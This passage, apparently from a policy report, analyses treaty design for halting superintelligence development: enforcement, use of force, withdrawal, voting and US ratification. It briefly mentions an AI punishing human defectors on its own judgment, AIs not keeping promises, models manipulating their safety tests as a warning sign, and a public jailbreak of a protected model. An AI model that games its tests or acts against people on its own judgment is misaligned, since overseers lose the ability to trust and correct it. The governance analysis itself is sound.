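Governments that did not want to wait for better technology could use blunter rules. Inspectors can confirm that a chip is switched off far more easily than that it is doing only permitted work. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore have to shut down more chips, or use more inspectors, than one signed after engineers had shown that the taps and guarantee processors work. That would make the agreement more burdensome just when governments were deciding whether to join.

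## Enforcing, relaxing and leaving an agreement

When a check fails, the other parties have to decide whether someone cheated and how to respond. They also need to agree in advance when the limits will end and what happens if a party leaves early.

### From suspicion to penalty

The draft by Scher and colleagues adapts its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortens the deadlines. A government that suspects another of a violation informs that government and the treaty's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The accused government must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

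If the explanation isn't convincing, the accuser can ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. If the Council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which may include force.

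If the accused government used all the time it was allowed, inspectors would arrive at least six days after the complaint, plus however long the Council took to decide. In six days, a hidden site with 1,000 H100 chips could complete about half of a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit. The deadlines are therefore reasonable for small hidden sites. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s could finish the same run in under three hours, so only monitoring equipment already in the building could detect it in time.

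A more serious weakness is that the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of its council vote to stop it. If negotiators borrowed that rule, the United States and China would both have to object to prevent an inspection. Even this might not be enough, since no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

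The draft gives both countries all the data that the treaty's technical body collects. In a serious dispute, each would probably act on its own conclusions.

Penalties also have to come early, because sanctions imposed after training could punish the violator without removing the danger. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that once a state has trained a dangerous model, it may be unable to prove that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it.

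### Article XII and the use of force

Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues allows a member to take Protective Actions if it has credible evidence that anyone is building ASI or is about to start. These actions include cyberattacks on the project, seizure of its chips, and military strikes on its hardware. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

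The attacker must limit harm to civilians and may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. It must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. Other members promise not to retaliate. The Council reviews each operation only afterwards and can penalise a member that used force unnecessarily.

Article XII also covers states that never joined. MIRI expects members to begin with incentives, such as access to supervised computing power and help with the costs of monitoring. Members would refuse to sell chips to states that stayed out, ban imports of their AI services and threaten to arrest researchers who moved there to do forbidden work. The chips these states already owned would gradually wear out. Members could still use force if a state built up a dangerous project anyway.

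Other arms control treaties usually don't state such threats. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think clear consequences deter better, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. The precedents they cite include the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

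None of those targets had nuclear weapons. An attack on an American or Chinese data centre would be far more dangerous, and a promise not to retaliate would be hardest to believe when it mattered. Article XII resembles the threat of sabotage in MAIM but adds rules about evidence, warning and stopping. These rules could reduce misunderstandings, but a government under attack might still doubt that the attacker would stop at its data centres.

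The legal basis for using force is also weak. The UN Charter forbids force except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence, which Article 51 recognises "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues argue that ASI would threaten everyone so quickly that self-defence may have to come before any attack. Some lawyers accept force against an imminent attack, but a training run is far from being one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

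Members might consent to Protective Actions against one another, although lawyers would dispute how far a government can consent to future air strikes. Members cannot consent on behalf of states outside the treaty. The Security Council could make force against an outside state legal by authorising it, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto the authorisation.

The text applies to all states equally, but in practice the strongest would be treated differently, because the two states most likely to build ASI would run the Council and could best resist an attack. Scher and colleagues reply that decision-making has to reflect where power lies, and that other important states could join the Council later. Their reply is realistic, but it may not persuade a country such as India, which rejected the NPT as discriminatory.

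*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of ASI, is more hopeful. It argues that any government that understood the danger would fear for its own survival and so want to join the ban and help enforce it. It adds that even North Korea has not used its nuclear weapons. Governments that share this view of ASI may well act this way, but enforcement is mainly for governments that don't share it.

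### Making defection unprofitable

Between the United States and China, the most obvious penalty is to resume the race. Gan examines when that threat would work. In the main example, the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret breakout is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own programme and both end up in the open race. Cheating then stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32%:

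0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

A fairly unreliable inspection system could therefore deter a calculating government. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

The threat is credible in this example because a country gets 1 by restarting and only 0.6 by waiting while its rival advances. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe when both countries race and 20% when only one advances. If the chance when both race were 60%, restarting would be worth only 0.4, and the country would do better to wait. With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the threat stops being credible at about 53%. The governments that most fear a race have the strongest reason to sign, but they would also find it hardest to threaten credibly to race again. They would need another penalty, such as shutting down the cheater's chips.

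*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public agreement that anyone who gains an advantage by defecting should lose more than they gained. Manheim mainly expects the future ASI, rather than the other parties, to punish defectors. An ASI trained on public writing would probably know about the agreement. If it also shared human ideas about treachery, it might refuse to reward the people who broke their word to build it, or even punish them.

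The size of the penalty matters because punishment is uncertain. If a cheater who is punished loses twice what it gained, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment is above 50%. If it loses five times its gain, the threshold falls to 20%.

But the cheater would train the ASI and try to make it obedient. Manheim answers that an ASI indifferent to broadly accepted norms would be too untrustworthy for its own makers. A government confident that it could control an ASI would dismiss this warning, though, and a government with doubts would already have a reason not to build one. A misaligned ASI might also not care about human agreements. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AIs probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. The argument is about AIs' own promises,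 but it also gives a reason to doubt that they would enforce promises between governments.

An ASI would also have to decide who defected first, and each side would probably blame the other. Human governments could not reliably carry out the punishment instead, because a state with a decisive advantage could ignore them. Manheim admits that the proposal is not enough to ensure safety and expects it to shift incentives only "at least marginally". The proposal would be easy to add to a treaty, but penalties that take effect before anyone has an ASI would be far more credible.

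### Conditions for ending the limits

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defences, climate and ozone. None specified what had to happen before the whole treaty could end. They mostly explained what to do when one state wanted to leave. An agreement to halt ASI may need an end condition, unlike a permanent ban on biological weapons, because many supporters of a halt hope to build ASI safely one day.

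Finke uses personal judgement to rate possible conditions on four criteria, which are given here from most to least important in Finke's view. Accuracy means that a condition is met only when the dangers have really been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy the wording without making AI safe. Sovereignty means that a government can still leave the agreement if its view of AI changes. Verifiability means that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met, and precedent means that similar conditions have worked before.

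| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None specified | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
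| Progress in safety research and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The rating for an absence of incidents looks too high. Years without an accident under strict limits would be little evidence of how safe stronger AI would be, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose.

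Progress in safety is a more relevant basis for relaxing limits, but it is harder to measure. In one test Finke describes, people spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Parties to a treaty who had relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early.

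Finke therefore recommends imposing limits for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. This would give researchers time to learn how the limits affected safety work. But a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposal and refuse an extension.

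Scher and colleagues instead propose an agreement with no end date. The Council would have to agree to any fundamental change, so either the United States or China could keep the limits in place by itself. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits only when alignment research has a record of success over many years, experts agree that its methods work for ASI, and strong controls on misuse exist. They would also want a single, globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously.

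### A fixed term, a safety test or a vote

A fixed term suits a leading state that expects to keep its advantage. Both countries stop, and when the term ends the leader restarts still ahead, probably with more chips. The lagging state gains only if it can improve its position in the meantime, for example by building up its chip industry.

Successful safety research could make this worse for the lagging state. In the earlier payoff example, the leader preferred an equal agreement when the risk of catastrophe was 30%, because racing was worth only 0.84 to it. If research during the pause cut that risk to 15%, racing would be worth 1.02, and the leader would no longer want to renew on equal terms. The lagging state would get only about 0.26 from the race, so it should negotiate the terms of the restart before it signs, while the leader is still worried about catastrophe.

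If a safety test determines when development can resume, it matters a lot who may resume after someone passes. The leader would probably pass first, because it has more compute and stronger models to study. If only whoever passed could continue, the treaty would hold the lagging state back while its rival moved ahead. A fairer rule would make the leader share its safety methods, or let both countries resume together. But the leader would worry that its rival might dispute a genuine pass to keep it waiting.

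A consensus rule gives the lagging state the most power. It could block the leader's progress indefinitely or demand concessions in return for its consent, so the leader would probably insist on an easy right to withdraw. A majority vote of all members would also give states without frontier AI a say, but the United States and China both seem very unlikely to accept one.

The AI Futures Project's scenario has no single restart date for most of its course. The two countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they then pause in the mid-2030s to work on alignment, when AI is at about the level of the best human experts. For China this amounts to an enforced tie, which is better than it could expect from a fixed term.

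The same account calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of moving too slowly. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the scenario's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the deal collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk were constant, the chance would be about 28% over five years and 73% over twenty. The estimate is a guess about one imagined agreement, but it shows the difficulty with the halt of several decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind. A longer halt allows more safety research, but governments are less likely to keep to it until the end.

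### Withdrawal and North Korea

Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its supreme interests. It must give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and explain its reasons. (Finke gives the period as six months, but the treaty specifies three.) The departing state judges for itself whether the events are serious enough.

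North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, during a dispute over plutonium that inspectors suspected it had not declared, it gave notice of withdrawal, then suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. It announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, claiming it had already served all but one day of the notice period. Many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions, but North Korea did not give up its weapons.

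Powerful states have found it easier to leave agreements. The United States withdrew from its missile-defence treaty with Russia in 2002 after giving six months' notice. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in New START without formally withdrawing.

A treaty could leave out the withdrawal clause, but then fewer governments might sign it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, members of a treaty without such a clause usually can't leave unless all the others consent or the treaty implies a right to do so. A narrow exception covers a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks it might apply if a state outside the agreement had a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

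### How much warning withdrawal would give

North Korea's first nuclear test came almost four years after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state leaving an AI agreement could move much faster because it might already have the chips. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. A three-month notice period would be useful only if the other members could do something about those chips before it ended.

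Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. It would still face Protective Actions if it later tried to build ASI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these duties go beyond what they found in earlier treaties. A small country might comply under pressure, but the United States or China would be very unlikely to give up its chips after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave.

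They also suggest physical safeguards that would work without the departing state's cooperation. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, use chips that need regular approval from several governments, or keep important data centres in third countries. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* also recommends planning ahead for how compute would be controlled if a deal breaks down. However, the same chips run useful AI services, so a government could use a shutdown switch to damage its rival's economy in an unrelated crisis.

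Finke recommends only four months' notice, because members might need to leave quickly to stay ahead if a state outside the agreement started building a frontier data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months. But a short notice period gives less protection to the members left behind.

A long notice period could also put an honest member at a disadvantage. After two years of a pause, the follower in Gan's main example could catch up in less than six months, so a leader that had to give 12 months' notice before restarting would lose its lead. A treaty could avoid this by letting members suspend their obligations immediately after a proven breach, while requiring long notice for any other departure. But it would need a trusted way to establish a breach, because a state that wanted to leave immediately could accuse its rival of cheating. Under the consensus rule in the draft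 by Scher and colleagues, either superpower could also block a finding of breach.

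## Institutions and legal forms

An ASI agreement could create six jobs: assessing the science, setting limits, inspecting data centres, deciding whether a party has broken the agreement, sharing the benefits of permitted AI, and perhaps developing advanced AI jointly. The international law blog Völkerrechtsblog discusses a Chinese proposal for a world AI organisation and argues for a single treaty-based body that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and transfer technology. Scher and colleagues wrote one draft agreement but expect its contents to be divided among several. Governments also divided the equivalent nuclear work. They founded the inspectorate in 1957, concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and left missile limits to the two superpowers.

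### Six jobs and their usual models

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual template for assessing science. Hundreds of scientists review published research, and governments approve the summary line by line, so they can't easily dispute it later. A full assessment takes five to seven years. An AI panel that slow would describe models several generations old. Climate scientists publish most of their evidence, but AI companies keep much of what they know about their strongest models private, so an AI panel would need a right to see unpublished test results.

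Members of the Montreal Protocol can vote to tighten the limits on a listed chemical, and the change binds all of them without another round of ratification. An AI body would need this power even more, because algorithms keep improving. But its limits would be harder to set, because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, while chemists can measure how much ozone a chemical destroys.

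The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the obvious model for inspection. Its inspectors check a country's nuclear material against what it has declared, and aim to detect within about a month if enough plutonium for one bomb is missing. An ASI inspectorate would have less time, because a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in hours. A bigger difference is that it would mainly have to inspect its two strongest members, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspection of states without nuclear weapons and lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open.

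According to the Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei prefers a comparison with aviation, in which independent experts would test a frontier model before release and block it if it failed. Engineers know how to test a wing, but there is no agreed test for whether a very capable model is safe. A developer can also use a model for its own research without ever releasing it. The international part of aviation safety may transfer better to AI. The UN's aviation agency audits governments, not airlines, and checks whether they can license pilots, inspect aircraft and investigate accidents. After auditors found serious gaps in Thailand in 2015, Japan, South Korea and the United States restricted new flights by Thai airlines. An AI body could audit national regulators in the same way, but if the United States failed an audit, few countries could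 readily shut out American AI.

International courts have a poor record against great powers. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States for supporting rebels in Nicaragua. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It later blocked new judges for the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which stopped working in 2019. Neither superpower is likely to let a court decide whether it may build ASI. They might accept a panel of engineers that reports what happened and leaves the response to governments.

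The IAEA also shares the benefits of nuclear technology. It helps members use it in medicine and farming, and since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries that can't buy it elsewhere. An AI equivalent could guarantee access to a permitted model in a monitored data centre. Such a guarantee would have helped the foreign customers who lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. But unlike stored uranium, which stays useful for years, a stored model soon falls behind, so a leading state would have to keep supplying new ones.

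Of the six jobs, joint development would concentrate the most power. Its supporters usually point to CERN, the European physics laboratory. CERN's members pay according to their national income, and its founding convention bans military work and requires it to publish its results. But CERN costs less than $2 billion a year, while Leicht's plan for a middle-power frontier model would cost about $125 billion a year, and no government expects particle physics to decide a war. A joint ASI laboratory couldn't safely publish its results, and the host country might be tempted to seize them. In 1946 American experts wanted to spread nuclear plants across several countries to guard against seizure by a host, but a thief can copy model weights without taking over a plant.

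### Who gets a vote

| Voting design | What weaker states get | How a few could capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of the United States and China | China gets equality; the rest can only advise | The two could make exceptions for themselves |
| Consensus of a larger council | Each new member gets a veto | Any member could demand favours for its consent |
| Majority vote on an elected board | Some seats, and a chance to outvote a great power | Large donors could put pressure on members and staff |
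| Separate majorities of strong and weak states | A joint veto | A few large states could lead the weaker group |
| One vote per state | Formal equality | Rich states could buy votes |

The first design comes from the draft by Scher and colleagues. Its Executive Council rules on inspections and violations, appoints the head of the technical body, and sets that body's budget. Either country can veto the technical body's decisions. This is a good offer for China because it would have an equal vote despite trailing in AI and compute.

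Other members can do little more than recommend amendments, which the Council may ignore, and attend a review conference every three years. Amendments take effect as soon as the United States and China agree, so Brazil, for example, could acquire duties it never accepted. It could leave only after handing over or disabling its large chip clusters. A Brazilian university would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector to train a model with 10²³ operations.

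Taiwan, despite its chip factories, would probably have no vote under any of these designs, because China opposes its membership in international bodies. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States.

The main argument for a small Council is speed. If each member had an 80% chance of supporting a proposal, independently of the others, a Council of two would agree unanimously 64% of the time, a Council of five 33% and a Council of ten 11%. Scher and colleagues model their Council on the IAEA's board, but that board has 35 members and usually decides by majority. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against, and any one of them could have blocked the decision under a consensus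 rule.

Scher and colleagues also think consensus would protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. It would make the number in the treaty harder to raise, but as algorithms improved, the same number would allow more capable AI. The technical body's emergency changes lapse after 30 days, so a deadlocked Council would in effect loosen the limit. Negotiators could solve this by making the limit fall on a fixed schedule unless the Council agreed to stop it.

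Giving each state one vote can be defended on moral grounds. A commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch favours forums where every country has a seat, because AI will change economies, schools and hospitals even in countries that build no powerful models. But countries with only about 8% of the world's people could form a two-thirds majority in the UN General Assembly, and the superpowers won't let such a majority control their most valuable technology. Poor countries' votes can also be influenced. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% when the country held a temporary seat on the Security Council.

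The Montreal Protocol offers a compromise. If its members cannot reach consensus, they can tighten a limit by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. An AI treaty could similarly require a majority of the states with frontier developers and a majority of those without. If only the United States and China were in the first group, each would keep its veto, and the other states would gain a collective one. This would be much better for middle powers than the Council, and the superpowers would lose only the ability to change the rules against the wishes of most other members.

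### Legal forms and the US Senate

| Form | Approval needed in the United States | Who has a legal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ratified treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | States that join |
| Executive agreement | The president, sometimes with a majority in both houses of Congress | States that join |
| Framework convention with protocols | Usually the same as a treaty, perhaps again for each protocol | States that join each part |
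| Security Council resolution | The president, through the American vote at the UN | All UN members, if the resolution is binding |
| Political commitment | The president | Nobody |

Under the US Constitution, the president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can block it. In 1920 the Senate voted 49 to 35 for the treaty that created the League of Nations, seven votes short of two-thirds. It rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1999 and approved New START by 71 to 26 in 2010.

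Presidents therefore usually avoid the procedure. A tax treaty with Chile, signed in 2010, did not get through it until 2023. *Treaties Don't Exist*, a blog post, reports that 94% of the international agreements the United States completed between 1946 and 1999 were not treaties in the constitutional sense. The president can make some agreements alone, and can submit others to Congress for approval by ordinary majorities. Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way in 1993. The Senate vote was 61 to 38, which would not have been enough for a treaty.

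An agreement on ASI might need approval from Congress. A 1961 law bars the president from committing the United States to limit its armaments except by treaty or with authorisation from Congress. Nixon used both routes in 1972, sending the limits on missile defences to the Senate as a treaty and the freeze on launchers to both houses. Lawyers could dispute whether a commercial data centre counts as an armament. But the United States would probably also need a new law to make its companies obey a training cap, as it did to carry out its promises on chemical weapons and CFCs.

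The Senate also limits what the United States can offer weaker states. In 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate agreement that set limits for rich countries but no new ones for developing countries. The Kyoto Protocol, concluded that December, set limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. Easier terms for China or poorer countries in a superintelligence agreement could meet the same resistance.

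Ratification gives less protection against withdrawal than its difficulty suggests. President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without a Senate vote. Executive agreements are even easier to leave. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement by executive agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. A lagging state that made lasting concessions in return for an American promise would have reason to ask for a treaty, or for American concessions as hard to reverse as its own.

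Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts and officials to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party makes sure its members ignore it. They think China favours arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can join an arms control treaty and cheat. This risk is a strong argument against a treaty without inspections but a weaker one against a treaty with them, because inspectors can count chips without relying on Chinese courts.

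A framework convention would bring weaker states into the negotiations early, but binding limits can take years to follow. Governments agreed on binding cuts two years after the ozone convention. After the climate convention, they took five years to agree on the first limits and another eight to bring them into force.

The Security Council can act faster than states can negotiate a treaty, and it can bind all states. In 2004 it ordered all states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. If the United States and China agreed on chip registration, a similar resolution could extend it to the whole world. It would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so Britain, France and Russia could each demand something in return. Most other states would have to obey rules that they had no part in writing.

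A political commitment is the quickest option. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying in September 2026 that a US-Chinese deal would not be hard because "this is like a one-page document". Short texts can last. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical weapons, has about 350 words and covered new weapons without amendment. The Chemical Weapons Convention runs to over 200 pages, and its members had to add Novichok nerve agents to its lists in 2019. But the Geneva Protocol did not provide for inspections, and Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s despite having joined it.

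Political commitments can also be long and detailed. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, which was not a treaty, Iran shipped out most of its enriched uranium and accepted intrusive inspections. The United States left three years later. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu, 2026) examines how non-binding AI rules can become binding law. Even the Trump administration, which had withdrawn earlier orders on AI oversight, set up a voluntary federal review framework for frontier models in June 2026. But Haggard and McKinney (2026), in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, think both the United States and the EU retreated from binding rules in 2026.

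*How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) argues that the AI companies' own warnings call for urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Some of this work doesn't have to wait for a treaty. Harold Koh, formerly the State Department's top lawyer, belongs to the Oxford Process, a group of experts whose statements on how existing law applies to cyber operations have each attracted more than 100 signatures. The group plans to take up AI too, according to Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI*.

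Smaller states could argue that existing law forbids a country from allowing a reckless ASI project on its territory. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states. A government making this argument would have to prove the danger, and no court could hear a case against the United States or China without that country's consent.

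### Warning signs and brakes without trust

Shlomit Wagman is a former chair of the risk group at the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) favors financial regulation as a model for AI and rejects nuclear arms control, because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure. FATF operates without a treaty. Its members agree on standards, experts review each country, and countries with serious failings go on a public list that makes foreign banks wary of them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduces a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

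Wagman proposes that independent panels judge states and companies by results, because detailed technical rules would be out of date within months. Those that complied would get market access and cooperation, and the rest would face rising costs. She thinks that a US-Chinese understanding is essential but that only a broader group, such as the G20, could make restraint last.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is good evidence that states can enforce standards without a treaty. It has listed countries as rich as the United Arab Emirates for weak controls on financial crime, but never the United States or China. It also reduces financial crime without eliminating it, which is acceptable for money laundering but might not be for ASI.

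In September 2026 Wagman proposed that the two countries stop trying to agree on how fast AI should advance and agree on when to brake. Possible warning signs include:

- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research without human help;
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual jumps in the use of compute;
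- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

If warning signs showed that AI was nearing a dangerous ability faster than safeguards were improving, developers would have to slow or pause certain steps before reaching it. The two governments would need to agree only on preventing a few catastrophes that neither wants, not on censorship, surveillance or military AI.

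Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes a similar approach, in which models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited tests, while the developer of a model above it would have to make a detailed case that the model was safe.

Outsiders can observe jumps in compute much more easily than the other signs, which appear inside companies. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong recommends tests that third parties can repeat and cryptographic records that reveal nothing about a model's weights. Much like Wagman, Dong wants to build tools that reduce the need for political trust instead of waiting for that trust to develop. These tools are at an early stage, so an agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on observing compute and on evaluators inside the companies.

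The brake would also affect the two countries unequally. The country in the lead would normally reach a warning sign first. If only that country had to stop, its rival could keep going until it caught up. China might like that rule, but the United States would probably insist that both stop together. Someone would have to decide whether a warning sign had appeared, and if that decision required consensus, the country about to lose its lead could block it.

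### From incident reports to binding limits

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead from today's politics to their treaty. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders sign a declaration, pledge not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and start sharing information and researching verification. In the second, they exchange confidential reports every year and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they negotiate limits and test the verification methods, and in the fourth, the treaty takes effect. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make ASI dangerous, and the sixth is for building it safely.

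Incident reporting is the easiest part to start with, because governments already require it at home. According to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including stolen model weights and loss of control, New York gives them about 72 hours to report, and China also requires rapid reporting. Washington and Beijing could share the most serious reports with each other through an incident channel. Either government might still hide a theft or a loss of control that made it look weak.

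Common tests would come next. GCSP sees a shared instinct among governments that somebody should test models for a few specific dangers before release. Scientists could standardise and publish some tests, but other tests would have to stay secret because they would help people build weapons. If both countries used the same tests, a warning sign would mean the same thing in each. But writing standards can take longer than governments expect. The EU postponed its rules for certain high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027 because the necessary standards and tools weren't ready.

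The yearly reports in the second stage would prepare for chip registration. They would cover the purpose and abilities of the most consequential AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the location and capacity of data centres, but not weights or algorithms. Other states could volunteer similar figures. Once the treaty took effect, inspectors would start with the largest clusters:

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalent chips | Deadline for monitoring | Time the smallest such cluster needs for 10²⁴ operations |
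|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

Each deadline falls roughly when the smallest cluster in its group could finish a forbidden run. Larger clusters in the group could finish sooner. One with 9,000 chips would need only about 31 hours but could stay unmonitored until day 10. Scher and colleagues would reduce this risk by having governments track clusters above 1,000 chips before the treaty begins. Their timetable also conflicts with the treaty text, which gives governments 120 days to register every cluster above 16 chips.

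Binding limits would follow in the fourth stage, when both sides had some experience with the checks.

### Whether small steps save time or waste it

Nuclear diplomacy began with small steps. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say is a bad*, a LessWrong post, notes that the first treaty to deal with nuclear weapons, in 1959, only banned nuclear tests and radioactive waste in Antarctica. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed on missile limits in 1972. Officials on both sides learned each other's procedures through these steps, and a failed small step would have done them little harm.

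*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* favours a separate regime for each problem, such as autonomous weapons, because governments are more likely to agree on a narrow subject. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* advises against treating the US-Chinese dialogue as an arms control negotiation, and says that even a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines is too much to expect in the next phase of the dialogue.

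That may be right about what the two governments would accept now, but 13 years passed between the Antarctic Treaty and limits on missiles. If the first three stages of the plan by Scher and colleagues took a year each and algorithms improved at the historical rate, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²² by the time the limits began to be as strict as it would be today. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that delay would spread AI hardware more widely and might give governments time to build secret facilities.

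A limited agreement can also reduce the pressure for a broader one. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Public alarm about fallout faded, and both superpowers tested more after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and it is still not in force. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, doubts that a grand bargain is realistic but warns that a deal covering only what both sides accept today could lock them into rules that AI soon makes obsolete.

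The most useful early steps are probably those that shorten later stages. Governments could start tracking chips and testing verification equipment now, and almost any later limit would require both. A declaration of principles would be easier to agree on but would not save inspectors time.

The order also matters to China. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, China would reveal its data centres in the second stage, before the United States had accepted any limit on training. Henry Wallace objected to the same order in the Baruch Plan. The two countries could instead sign the limits at the start and leave them inactive until an agreed warning sign appeared or a fixed date passed, whichever came first. China would then disclose its data centres in return for limits the United States had already signed, and neither country would have to start negotiating limits during an emergency.

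## The official talks between the United States and China

The plan by Scher and colleagues starts with a declaration by the American and Chinese leaders and some sharing of information. The official talks have reached roughly that stage. The two governments have agreed to discuss AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have announced no limit on how capable AI may become.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

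Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology companies. The two governments issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

Biden and Xi achieved a little more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment with no means of checking it, and it probably required neither side to give anything up, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision. It also did not cover conventional weapons or the AI systems that might advise a leader during a crisis. But the two governments published matching sentences,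 so the Lima statement is a useful standard for judging later announcements.

### From Beijing to Washington, 2026

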